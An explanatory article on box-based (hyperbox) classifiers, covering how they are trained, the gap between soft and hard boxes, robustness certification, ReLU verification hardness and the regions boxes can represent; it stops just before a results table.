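# Box-based classifiers: neural models whose decision regions are unions of axis-aligned boxes

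## Decision regions, boxes and certificates

A box-based classifier, also called a hyperbox classifier, is a machine-learning model that assigns a class to any input that lies in at least one of that class's boxes. Each box sets a lower and an upper limit on every feature of the input. The survey *Hyperbox based machine learning algorithms* (Khuat, Ruta and Gabrys, 2019) traces these models back to the fuzzy min-max neural network, which P. K. Simpson introduced in 1992. Much of their appeal is that people can read each box as a plain rule. More recently, researchers have also hoped that the boxes' flat, axis-parallel sides make it easier to prove things about the model's behaviour.

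A classifier here is a function that takes a list of d numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the largest score. The decision region of a class is the set of inputs to which the classifier assigns that class. The decision boundary is the set of points that have inputs of different classes arbitrarily close to them. Decision regions cover the whole input space, including parts with no training examples, so two models can agree on every example in a data set and still have very different regions.

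### Boxes as rules

A box is the set of inputs in which every feature x_i satisfies l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i. With d features, describing a box takes 2d numbers, the lower limits l and the upper limits u. The box is usually written [l₁, u₁] × … × [l_d, u_d]. Some models store different numbers. The model in *End-to-End Neural Network Training for Hyperbox-Based Classification* (Martins, Lülf and Gieseke, 2023) stores the lower corner and the side lengths, and adds the two to get the upper corner.

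The rule "age between 30 and 45 AND income above 20,000" is a box in two features, with l = (30, 20,000) and u = (45, ∞). An infinite limit leaves the box unbounded on that side. (Strictly, the rule and the box differ at an income of exactly 20,000, which "above" excludes but the box includes because it contains its faces.) A feature with no finite limit on either side drops out of the rule, so a box in a hundred features may give a rule with only two conditions. A single box cannot express a condition that ties features together, such as "income at least 500 times age".

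A union-of-boxes classifier gives the class "positive" exactly when the input lies in at least one of its boxes. If membership in a box counts as 1 and non-membership as 0, the classifier's output is the largest of the membership values. In words, the model is an OR of rules, each of which is an AND of conditions. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, learn treatment policies of this kind and illustrate the format with an invented drug. A patient should get it

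- if aged at most 60, weighing at most 80 kg and with mild symptoms, OR
- if aged at most 40, weighing at most 80 kg and with severe symptoms, OR
- if aged at most 30, weighing at most 100 kg and with severe symptoms.

A 35-year-old of 75 kg with severe symptoms qualifies under the middle rule. At 90 kg the same patient is outside that rule's weight range and qualifies under none of the rules. With more than two classes, each class can have its own family of boxes. The training method in *Morphological Perceptron with Competitive Layer* (2025) does this and penalises boxes that contain samples from another class.

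When every feature is a yes-or-no value, coded 1 or 0, a union of boxes is equivalent to a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs. For example, with three features, the condition "x₁ AND NOT x₃" is the box [1, 1] × [0, 1] × [0, 0], where the first feature must be 1, the last must be 0, and the middle one can be either. This box contains two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Every AND corresponds to a box in this way, and every non-empty box to an AND. Logicians and complexity theorists have studied DNF for decades, and their results also apply to unions of boxes on yes-or-no features.

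### Two boxes side by side

We use a small example with two features throughout. Let box A be [0, 2] × [0, 2] and box B be [2, 4] × [0, 2], and let the classifier output "positive" on their union and "negative" elsewhere. The input (1, 1) is positive because it lies in A, (3, 1) is positive because it lies in B, and (5, 1) is negative because it lies in neither. The input (2, 1) lies on the face that the two boxes share, so it belongs to both.

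The union of A and B is the single box [0, 4] × [0, 2], so one rule could have replaced the two. The shared face at x₁ = 2 is an edge of each box, but only its two endpoints are on the decision boundary, since the inputs just to its left and right are all positive. Many different lists of boxes can describe the same region, so a list contains more detail than the region it describes.

### Robust radius and certificates

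A common worry about classifiers is that a tiny change to an input flips the class. One way to define "tiny" is to limit how much each feature can change. The ℓ∞ ball of radius r around a centre c is the set of inputs in which no feature differs from c by more than r. It is the box [c₁ − r, c₁ + r] × … × [c_d − r, c_d + r], whose sides are all equal. Because the same r applies to every feature, the units matter. With age in years and income in dollars, a radius of 5 allows changes of up to five years and five dollars, so practitioners usually rescale the features first.

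The robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest input with a different class, measured here in the ℓ∞ norm. In the two-box example, the ball of radius 1 around (2, 1) is [1, 3] × [0, 2], which is entirely positive. Any larger ball extends past x₂ = 2 and includes negative inputs, so the robust radius is 1. For the negative input (5, 4), the nearest positive input is the corner (4, 2). The two differ by 1 in the first feature and 2 in the second, and the ℓ∞ distance is the larger difference, so the robust radius is 2.

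The left half of the ball around (2, 1) lies in A and the right half lies in B, so neither box contains the whole ball. The input lies on a face of each box, so checking the boxes one at a time would give a safe distance of 0, although the true value is 1.

A certificate is a proof that the class stays the same throughout a stated set of inputs, usually an ℓ∞ ball. A certificate for radius r shows that the robust radius is at least r. A counterexample is an input in the set that gets a different class. Testing can find counterexamples, but it cannot provide a certificate on its own because a ball contains infinitely many inputs.

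A counterexample is much easier for an outsider to check than a proof that a property holds. The annual competition for neural-network verification tools takes this into account, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers often do not know the right result in advance. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, since the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it.

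### ReLU networks

The natural comparison for a box-based classifier is the ReLU network, one of the most widely used kinds of neural network. It consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values to get a number z, then outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative.

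Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, gives an example with one input and two hidden units that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x). At x = 3 the units output 3 and 0, so the network outputs 3; at x = −3 they output 0 and 3, so it outputs −3. The network returns its input, but it uses a different unit on each side of zero. In larger networks too, the output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches between active and inactive, and the linear pieces meet without a jump where a unit switches. Because the weighted sums mix features, the decision boundary can run at any angle.

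### Why exact verification is hard

An exact verifier always finishes with either a certificate or a counterexample. For a ReLU network, the obvious method is to check each pattern of active and inactive units separately. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, even though each network had 300 ReLU units and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This was possible because the algorithm could ignore many of the units during the search. The number of patterns therefore shows only that the obvious method is slow. Whether another method is always fast is a question for complexity theory.

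The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Finding such a setting may take a long search, but checking one is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Satisfiability is NP-complete. Most researchers expect that no fast methods exist for NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved this, and it is known as the P versus NP question.

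Problems in the class coNP have short evidence for every "no", rather than for every "yes" as in NP. A problem is coNP-complete when its opposite question is NP-complete, and it too has no fast method unless P = NP. Certification means deciding whether all inputs in a ball get the same class. The opposite question is whether some input in the ball gets a different class, and a "yes" to that question has checkable evidence. Wurm proves that certification is coNP-complete for ReLU networks and ℓ∞ balls. In that proof, the evidence for a "no" is a pattern of active and inactive units together with the output condition that fails. A linear programme then confirms that some input in the ball fits both.

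The other half of the proof, that the problem is at least as hard as satisfiability, requires encoding a logical formula in a network. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a simple construction. The formula is an AND of m clauses, and each clause is an OR of three literals, such as "a OR b OR NOT c". Each variable becomes a feature x between 0 and 1, and its negation has the value 1 − x. Each clause gets four ReLU units. Three of them each contribute ⅔ · max(0, v − ½), where v is the value of one literal, and the fourth subtracts max(0, v̄ − ⅓), where v̄ is the average of the three values. When every feature is 0 or 1, the four units combine to give the following values.

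| True literals in the clause | Three literal units add | Fourth unit subtracts | Clause contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

Each true clause adds ⅓ to the network's output, and each false clause adds nothing. Soltanalian also proves that fractional inputs never give a higher output than the best 0-or-1 input. The maximum output is therefore m/3 if some setting of the variables makes every clause true, and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise.

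This can be restated in terms of robust radius. Let the class be "high" when the output exceeds (m − 1)/3 and "low" otherwise. The allowed inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every feature equals ½. At that point each clause contributes −⅙, so the class is "low". The point's robust radius is at least ½ exactly when no setting satisfies the formula. A fast exact certifier for ReLU networks would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

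Verification remains hard under several natural restrictions. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that it is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP) even with one hidden layer and a single output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that finding a bad input is NP-complete even when no layer has more than four units. Soltanalian's main result is that adding small random noise to all the weights does not remove the worst-case difficulty, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

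The hardness result by Froese and colleagues applies to boxes because it holds for every set of inputs that contains at least a small ball. The hardness comes from the network, not from the shape of the set being tested. Testing a box-shaped set, such as an ℓ∞ ball, therefore does not by itself make certification easier. If boxes help with certification, it must be because the classifier's decision region consists of them.

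All these theorems concern the worst case. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and verification tools have improved steadily since Reluplex. But in 2026 Ladner and colleagues still described neural network verification as an open problem.

### Three questions about box-based classifiers

Tschernutter and colleagues prove that their box-based policies can approximate essentially any yes-or-no function of numerical features as closely as one likes, given enough boxes and enough data. The theorem gives no useful limit on the number of boxes needed, and a slanted boundary could need a great many.

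The number of boxes also determines whether people can read the model. One box is a short rule, but Khuat and colleagues warn that fuzzy min-max networks can produce too many boxes for a compact set of rules. Some researchers therefore extract a decision tree from these networks instead.

For certification, we can check whether a single box contains a ball by comparing their limits on each feature. But the ball around (2, 1) is safe even though neither A nor B contains it, so an exact method must check whether many boxes together cover a ball. How hard is this compared with verifying a ReLU network?

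## How a box network computes and is trained

The oldest methods for learning boxes from data move the limits by fixed rules. Newer methods treat the limits as the weights of a neural network and adjust them by gradient descent. Gradient descent needs a smooth substitute for the yes-or-no membership test, so the trained model is not quite a union of boxes.

### Growing boxes one example at a time

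Simpson (1992), in *Fuzzy min-max neural networks. I. Classification*, builds boxes in a single pass through the training data. The network has one unit for each box and one output for each class, and its input features are usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Each box unit computes a membership value, which is 1 inside the box and falls as the input moves away from it. The network assigns an input to the class of the box with the highest membership, so inputs outside every box also get a class, and the decision regions are larger than the boxes.

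The survey by Khuat and colleagues sets out the learning rule. Suppose the positive class has the box [0.2, 0.4] × [0.2, 0.4] and a new positive example arrives at (0.5, 0.3). The algorithm stretches the box just far enough to include the example, giving [0.2, 0.5] × [0.2, 0.4], provided the average side length stays within a limit chosen by the user. The average here is 0.25, so a limit of 0.3 would allow it. If no positive box could stretch to include the example within the limit, the algorithm would create a new box containing only that example.

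Next, the algorithm checks for overlaps with boxes of other classes. The stretched box overlaps the negative box by 0.06 in the first feature and by 0.08 in the second. The algorithm removes the overlap in the first feature, where it is smaller, by moving the positive box's upper limit and the negative box's lower limit to the midpoint, 0.47.

Contraction can make the network misclassify an example it has just processed. With these invented numbers, the new positive example ends up outside both boxes, 0.03 beyond the positive box and only 0.02 below the negative one. The negative box therefore has the higher membership, and the network classifies the example as negative. Khuat and Gabrys (2020), in *Random Hyperboxes*, note that contraction reduces predictive accuracy.

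The order of the examples also affects which boxes the algorithm builds. For example, with one feature, a size limit of 0.4, and positive examples presented in the order 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, the algorithm builds the box [0.1, 0.4] and a separate box for 0.7. In the reverse order, it builds [0.4, 0.7] and a separate box for 0.1. An input at 0.55 lies in a box only in the second case.

Gabrys (2002), in *Agglomerative Learning Algorithms for General Fuzzy Min-Max Neural Network*, also attributes the unwanted overlaps to expanding boxes based on one example at a time, when using all the data would often lead to different expansions. Gabrys's alternative starts with a tiny box around every example and repeatedly merges the two most similar boxes of a class, unless the merged box would overlap another class. The order of the examples then makes no difference. However, the full version compares all pairs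 of boxes, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of examples.

Gabrys also changed the membership function. Simpson's version averages a score for each limit of a box, with two limits per feature. With 100 features, an input that badly violates one limit and satisfies the other 199 still gets a membership of at least 0.995. Gabrys takes the smallest score instead of the average, so one bad violation reduces the membership to 0.

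Gao, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Fuzzy reinforced hyperbox neural network*, describe these networks' dependence on the expansion setting as an open problem, because different settings produce different boxes from the same data.

### Peeling a box down

*Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) presents the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which looks for regions with unusually high values of some output that people can describe with simple rules. When the output is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, PRIM looks for boxes with a high share of positives.

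PRIM starts with one box around all the data and removes a thin slice from one side at a time. Suppose the box holds 100 examples, 40 of them positive, and each slice contains 10 examples. With two features there are four possible slices, since PRIM can remove the lowest or the highest values of either feature. If the four slices contain 1, 3, 4 and 6 positives, PRIM removes the one with 1 positive. The box then holds 39 positives among 90 examples, so the share of positives has risen from 40% to 43%.

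The peeling continues until few examples remain. PRIM then tries moving the sides back outwards, in case an early cut removed too much. The analyst picks a box from the resulting sequence, usually using data held back from the peeling. To find another box, PRIM sets aside the examples in the chosen one and starts again on the rest.

The "patient" in PRIM's name refers to its thin slices. Six cuts that each remove a tenth of the data leave 531 of 1,000 examples, whereas six cuts of half leave about 16. Thin slices leave more data for later choices, so a poor early cut does less harm. But PRIM still finds its boxes one at a time and never adjusts an earlier box in light of a later one.

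### The box neuron

Gradient descent can adjust all the boxes together. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training data, and then changes every weight slightly to reduce it. Martins and colleagues designed their network, HyperNN, to be trained this way.

Gradient descent cannot train a box through the hard membership test. Take box A from the running example, [0, 2] × [0, 2], and a positive training example at (3, 1). The test returns 0, and it still returns 0 if the upper limit of the first feature rises from 2 to 2.01. The gradient is therefore zero, and the box stays where it is, however badly it is placed. The output changes only when a face of the box passes through the example, and at that point it jumps, so the gradient is undefined.

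Binary cross-entropy, the loss HyperNN uses, also causes a problem if scores can only be 0 or 1. The loss is −log p for a positive example with score p and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, so a single mistake makes it infinite, and a model with one mistake has the same loss as a model with a thousand.

HyperNN replaces the hard test with a soft one. Each box neuron stores its lower corner θm and side lengths θl, whose sum gives the upper limits. It then does the following:

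1. It subtracts the lower limits from the input, and the input from the upper limits. The results are the slacks: how far the input is inside each limit, counted negative outside.
2. It finds the smallest lower slack and the smallest upper slack. The input is in the box exactly when neither is negative.
3. It passes each of the two through a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z/τ)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at z = 0.
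4. It multiplies the two results to get a score h between 0 and 1.

The temperature τ sets how gradual the test is. A slack of 2.2τ gives a sigmoid value of about 0.9, so a small τ brings the soft box close to the hard one.

The output neuron combines the scores h₁, …, h_M of the M boxes. An ordinary maximum would send gradient information to only one box, so HyperNN uses a smooth maximum:

S = (h₁·exp(h₁/φ) + … + h_M·exp(h_M/φ)) / (exp(h₁/φ) + … + exp(h_M/φ))

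This is a weighted average that gives high scores much larger weights. As φ approaches 0, it approaches the true maximum, and for very large φ it is close to a plain average.

The table applies these formulas to boxes A and B from the running example, using the illustrative values τ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1. Box B is [2, 4] × [0, 2].

| Input | Score for A | Score for B | Combined score | Hard boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
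| (1, 1), centre of A | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.775 | positive |
| (2, 1), on the shared face | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.440 | positive |
| (0, 2), a corner of A | 0.250 | 0.009 | 0.230 | positive |
| (5, 1), outside both | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.078 | negative |

### One training step

For box A alone, with the positive example at (3, 1) and τ = 0.5, the smallest lower slack is 1, in the second feature, and the smallest upper slack is −1, in the first. The sigmoids give 0.88 and 0.12, so the score is 0.105 and the loss is 2.25.

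The gradient now points towards a better box. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the box from [0, 2] × [0, 2] to about [0.18, 2.35] × [−0.02, 1.98] and raises the score to 0.19. The right side moves towards the example, as it should. The left side moves too, because the upper limit is the sum of the corner and the side length, and the step increases both. If there are positive examples near the old left side, their gradients must move it back.

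When a network has several boxes, most of the gradient from a missed positive example goes to the nearest box. If (5, 1) were a positive example, almost all of its gradient would go to B, whose score there is about 50 times that of A.

HyperNN keeps an ordinary minimum over the features, although this has the same drawback as an ordinary maximum over the boxes. Only the feature with the smallest lower slack and the one with the smallest upper slack receive a gradient. With 100 features, one example can therefore adjust at most two features of each box. The others are adjusted only by examples in which they have the smallest slack.

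### Results on nine data sets

Martins and colleagues tested HyperNN on nine data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used to compare methods. The data sets range in size from iris flowers, with 150 examples and 4 features, to forest cover types, with 581,012 examples and 54 features. Seven of the nine have more than two classes, so they turned these into yes-or-no problems by setting one class against all the others.

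The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). Accuracy would have been misleading. One data set has 26 classes, one for each letter of the alphabet. If they are about equally common, a model that always predicts "negative" is right 96% of the time but has an F1 score of 0.

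The experiments compared HyperNN with PRIM and a fuzzy min-max network. They used 70% of each data set for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over three runs. The fuzzy network had not finished training on the larger data sets after ten hours, so it has no results for them. On the other data sets, all three methods reached similar F1 scores. HyperNN trained faster on almost all the data sets, and on two of the larger ones (satellite images and vehicle sensor data) it came close to PRIM's F1 score in a fraction of the time.

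In the paper's results section, HyperNN classifies about as well as the other two box methods and trains faster, which is a weaker result than the "superior classification results" claimed in the abstract. The speed advantage is hard to attribute to the method alone, because HyperNN ran on a graphics processor and the other two did not. The experiment also includes no ordinary neural network or ensemble of decision trees, so it does not show how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a box method.

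The user chooses the number of boxes, M, in advance. The researchers tried values up to about 30. Extra boxes barely helped on the iris, wine and breast cancer data. On the letter, vehicle sensor and forest data, they quickly improved the F1 score but slowed training and prediction. On blood donor data, going from 10 boxes to 20 lowered the score, which the researchers attributed to overfitting, where the model fits accidents of the training data.

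The project page, *Neural Network For Learning Hyperboxes*, lists a 2024 version of the work in the journal *Neurocomputing* and links to the code.

### How soft boxes differ from hard ones

After training, a user can remove the sigmoids and the smooth maximum and keep only the box limits. This hardening gives a true union of boxes, but it also changes the classifier in a way that follows from the formulas.

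Suppose the soft model classifies a point as positive when its score is at least ½. On a face of a box, one of the two sigmoids equals ½ and the other is below 1, so the box's score is just under ½ if the opposite side is far away compared with τ. At a corner where a lower face meets an upper face, such as (0, 2) in box A, both sigmoids equal ½ and the score is only ¼. At (0, 0), where two lower faces meet, the score is nearly ½. The soft model therefore excludes more of the box near some corners than near others, and which corners depends on how the user coded the features. Replacing "age" with "years until 100" would swap them. A single sigmoid of the smallest slack would avoid this, because it equals ½ everywhere on the surface of the box.

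If any side of a box is shorter than about 1.76τ, no input can be far enough from both ends of that side to score ½, even at the box's centre. With τ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.88. A box this narrow may contain no positive inputs in the soft model, but become entirely positive after hardening.

The smooth maximum lowers the scores further. Suppose there are ten boxes and φ = 0.1, and one box gives an input a score of ½ while the other nine give it 0. The combined score is

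0.5 × e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 74.2 / 157.4 ≈ 0.47.

With 100 boxes, the combined score would be 0.30, even though the extra boxes are irrelevant to this input. Unlike a true maximum, the smooth maximum can also fall when a score rises. If one of the nine zeros becomes 0.1, the combined score drops from 0.471 to 0.468.

At a threshold of ½, hardening can turn negatives into positives but never the reverse. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so a combined score of ½ requires at least one box with a score of ½ or more. This requires both of the box's sigmoids to be above ½, which happens only strictly inside the box. Every input that the soft model classifies as positive is therefore positive for the hard boxes too, whatever the values of τ and φ. With a lower threshold this guarantee fails, because the soft model may classify inputs outside every box as positive.

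### How much accuracy hardening costs

Martins and colleagues do not report separate F1 scores for hardened boxes. The closest measurements come from logic gate networks, whose units are operations such as AND and OR. During training, each unit is a smooth mixture of possible gates, and afterwards it keeps only the most likely one. The resulting difference in performance is called the discretization gap.

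The measured gaps vary considerably. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a possible accuracy loss of 3%. In *LILogic Net* (2025), the gap was noticeable early in training but shrank to less than 0.1 percentage points by the end, as the choice of each gate became more certain. These figures do not apply to boxes, whose limits and temperature raise different problems, but they show that the loss can be negligible or substantial, so users have to measure it for the model they have trained.

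A small gap between the smooth and discrete networks does not guarantee a good model. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that the gap can have either sign, so the discrete network may be better than the smooth one. Even with no gap, another choice of gates might perform better. The same caution applies to boxes, because gradient descent optimizes their limits for the soft model, and those limits may not be the best ones for hard boxes.

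One remedy is to harden the model gradually during training, so that the remaining parts can adapt. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) tried this on a six-layer image classifier. Hardening more layers during training made the gap smaller, but hardening all of them did not give the best final accuracy, probably because the network lost the ability to learn too early. For a box network, the equivalent would be to lower τ and φ step by step. But at a low temperature the sigmoid is almost flat except close to the faces, so most examples already on the correct side have hardly any influence on the limits.

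Another approach uses hard tests throughout. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this for decision trees, whose splits are also limits on single features. The tree makes hard yes-or-no decisions when it computes its output, but the training procedure calculates gradients as if those decisions were smooth. With this method, called a straight-through operator, the model computes outputs the same way in training and in use, but the gradients are not the true gradients of the loss. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) compares strict and smooth tests in training a rule-based classifier.

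Some recent methods replace gradient descent on soft boxes with other optimisation methods. *Morphological Perceptron with Competitive Layer* sets up a constrained optimisation problem, similar to the one behind support vector machines, and solves it by a convex-concave procedure, which repeatedly replaces the difficult part of the problem with a linear approximation and solves the easier problem that results. Liapis, Tsoka and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Interpretable Optimisation-Based Approach for Hyper-Box Classification*, also treat the choice of boxes as an optimisation problem. The survey by Khuat and colleagues describes a 2009 method by Xu and Papageorgiou that places boxes by mixed-integer programming, with constraints that keep boxes of different classes from overlapping.

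### Which model a certificate covers

The difference between soft and hard boxes matters most for certification. For the hard boxes A and B, the input (2, 1) is positive and has a robust radius of 1. The soft model in the table gives the same input a score of 0.44 and so classifies it as negative. Along the line x₂ = 1, the soft model is negative for every x₁ between about 1.8 and 2.2, an interval in the middle of the certified ball. A certificate based on the limits of the boxes would therefore be correct for the hard boxes but not for the soft model.

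Lowering the temperature τ narrows the strip between two touching boxes in the soft model but cannot remove it, because every input on their shared face scores below ½ for both boxes at any temperature. The strip can close only if the boxes overlap.

A certificate that the soft model is positive throughout a ball also holds for the hard boxes, by the argument above. A certificate that the soft model is negative throughout a ball may not hold, because hardening may make some of those inputs positive.

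Anyone using the box limits for certification should therefore harden the model first, then certify and deploy the same hard boxes. The hardened classifier's accuracy and F1 score can differ from the soft network's, so they need to be measured again on held-out data. At a threshold of ½, hardening never turns a positive prediction negative, so recall cannot fall, but precision will fall if many of the newly positive inputs are actually negative.

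## Which regions boxes can form, compared with a ReLU network

Every face of a box lies where one feature equals a fixed number, so the decision boundary of a hard union of boxes consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to one axis. A ReLU network can place its boundary at any angle. ReLU networks can represent any finite union of boxes exactly, but they can also form many regions that no finite union of boxes matches exactly. Boxes can approximate those regions, with some error near the boundary.

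### Regions made of grid cells

In the running example, boxes A = [0, 2] × [0, 2] and B = [2, 4] × [0, 2] have limits at 0, 2 and 4 in the first feature and at 0 and 2 in the second. The limits divide the first axis into seven pieces, which are the three limits themselves and the four open intervals around them. The second axis is divided into five pieces in the same way. Each cell combines one piece from each axis, so the grid has 7 × 5 = 35 cells. The union of A and B contains 15 of them, and the negative region contains the other 20.

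Extending the faces of finitely many boxes across the whole input space divides it into a grid. Each cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside each box, so the union of the boxes consists of whole cells. Each cell is also a box, provided that a box may exclude some of its faces. Finite unions of boxes are therefore exactly the regions made of cells of some finite axis-aligned grid.

The union, intersection and complement of such regions are therefore also finite unions of boxes. If two regions have different grids, overlaying the grids turns both regions into sets of cells of one finer grid, and the operations select cells from it. The complement of A and B, for example, is the union of the four unbounded boxes x₁ < 0, x₁ > 4, x₂ < 0 and x₂ > 2. *Polyhedrons and Perceptrons Are Functionally Equivalent* (2013) describes the general structure, which is built from half-spaces, the sets of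 inputs on one side of a flat boundary. Boxes are the special case where each half-space limits a single feature.

Boxes are allowed to omit some of their faces so that the complement of a finite union of boxes can also be a finite union of boxes. If every box included all its faces, the union would contain its whole boundary, and the complement would contain none of that boundary. This rarely matters in practice, because the faces have no volume.

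Decision trees and forests produce regions of the same kind. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) points out that if each split in a forest tests one feature, the forest's output is constant on each of finitely many boxes. This holds even though the forest sums its trees' outputs instead of joining boxes by OR.

### Fitting any consistent data set

Boxes can fit any finite data set in which no input appears with two labels. One way is to put each positive example in a box small enough to exclude every negative one. Daniel and Yeung (2019), in *A Constructive Approach for One-Shot Training of Neural Networks*, describe a version that uses a grid of equal cubes, fine enough that no cube contains examples of two classes.

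The argument extends from finite data sets to whole regions if there is a gap between the classes. For example, if all inputs lie in a bounded domain and every positive input is at least 0.1 from every negative one in ℓ∞ distance, we can cover the domain with a grid of cubes with sides of 0.05. The cubes that contain a positive input then cover the whole positive class and contain no negative inputs. Cunha and Valle (2023), in *Training Single-Layer Morphological Perceptron Using Convex-Concave Programming*, cite a similar theorem by Ritter and Urcid for networks that combine features by maxima and minima. It covers compact classes, which here means bounded classes that contain their own boundaries. Two such classes always have a gap between them if they have no point in common.

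Fitting the training data perfectly does not guarantee a good classifier. Ritter and Urcid's training method adds boxes until every training example is classified correctly. Cunha and Valle compared it with a much simpler model whose region is a single box with upper limits only (or the complement of one). On Ripley's data, a standard test set with two features, Ritter and Urcid's method averaged 79% accuracy on new examples and the single-box model averaged 87%. On another two-feature data set, made of artificial clusters, Ritter and Urcid's method did better, with 97% accuracy against 70%.

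### Why a slanted boundary is impossible

No finite union of boxes equals the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The half-plane contains the infinitely many points of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so if finitely many boxes covered it, one box would contain at least two of those points. Suppose they are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). A box that contains both allows x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6, and because it limits each feature separately, it also contains (0.5, 0.6). Its coordinates sum to 1.1, so it lies outside the half-plane. The same argument works for any two points on the line.

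The argument uses only a short piece of the line, so it still holds when the features are restricted to a bounded range. It also applies to curved boundaries such as circles.

### Small errors in volume

A staircase of boxes can approximate the half-plane. Within the unit square, the staircase has n boxes of equal width along the first feature, each extending from the bottom edge as high as it can while staying inside the half-plane. The boxes miss n triangles, each with an area of 1/(2n²), so the total error is 1/(2n). Ten boxes give an error of 5% of the square, and a hundred give 0.5%.

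A finite union of boxes can also approximate any measurable set in a bounded domain as closely as desired, as measured by volume. A set is measurable if it has a well-defined volume, as do circles, fractals and any region likely to arise in practice. The standard definition of volume in measure theory guarantees an infinite sequence of boxes that covers the set and has a total volume at most, say, 0.005 greater than the set's own. Because the total is finite, all the boxes after some point in the sequence have a combined volume below 0.005. Discarding them leaves a finite union that includes at most 0.005 of volume outside the set and misses less than 0.005 of the volume inside it. The same argument works for any other positive tolerance, although the number of boxes may be enormous.

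Uniform approximation is a stronger requirement because the error must be small at every input. A yes-or-no classifier's error at any input is either 0 or 1, so an error below 1 everywhere means no errors. Boxes cannot achieve this for the half-plane. The staircase with a hundred boxes still misclassifies every input inside its triangles.

Errors that occupy little volume can still change robust radii drastically. Suppose a classifier matches the half-plane except for one false positive box with sides of 0.001, far from the line. The error has an area of one millionth, but a negative input beside the box has a robust radius close to 0. A certificate for the target region therefore does not necessarily hold for a box model that approximates the region by volume.

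A well-placed staircase does better because every point in its missing triangles is within 1/(2n) of the slanted line in the ℓ∞ distance. So, away from the edges of the square, an input that the staircase classifies as positive has a robust radius at most 1/(2n) smaller than in the half-plane. With a hundred boxes, the difference is at most 0.005.

### Approximation by weighted boxes

*NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) proves several approximation theorems by building boxes inside a neural network. Each unit applies a function to every feature separately and then adds the results, which reverses the usual order. In the simplest version, the function is a step that returns 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, or vice versa.

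With d features, the sum of d steps equals d only if the input passes every threshold. A second step, with its threshold between d − 1 and d, picks out exactly these inputs. They form a corner region, a box with lower limits and no upper ones. The proof then combines corner regions into a bounded box. Let C(a, b) be 1 when x₁ ≥ a and x₂ ≥ b, and 0 otherwise. The unit square, without its upper faces, is

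C(0, 0) − C(1, 0) − C(0, 1) + C(1, 1).

At (0.5, 0.5) only the first term is 1, so the total is 1. At (0.5, 2) the first and third terms cancel, and at (2, 2) all four terms are 1 and the total is 0.

This construction uses 2ᵈ corner regions for one box with d features, which is more than a million for 20 features. This large number comes from the method of proof, since a box neuron needs only 2d limits.

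Weighted sums of boxes can take many values, unlike an OR of boxes, so they can approximate numerical functions as well as regions. Siciliano and colleagues prove that these sums can uniformly approximate any continuous function on the unit cube. The proof divides the cube into cells so small that the function hardly changes within each one, and gives each cell the function's value at one of its points. For x₁ + x₂, cells with sides of 0.005 keep the error below 0.01 everywhere. A classifier that answers positive when the approximate sum is at most 1 can be wrong only where the true sum is within 0.01 of 1. Its output is still constant on each cell, so its boundary is a staircase.

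For functions that may have jumps, the theorems guarantee only a small average error, or a small volume of inputs with a noticeable error. The average can weight inputs by how often they occur, which matters when the data lie in a set with zero volume. For example, three percentages that add up to 100 always lie on a plane, and an approximation that is good by volume could be wrong on all of them. The covering argument above also works with such weights, so an OR of boxes can make the share of misclassified inputs arbitrarily small.

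Siciliano and colleagues also trained their network on artificial data sets with 1,000 examples and two features between −1 and 1. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Logistic regression, included for comparison, has a single flat boundary that can lie at any angle.
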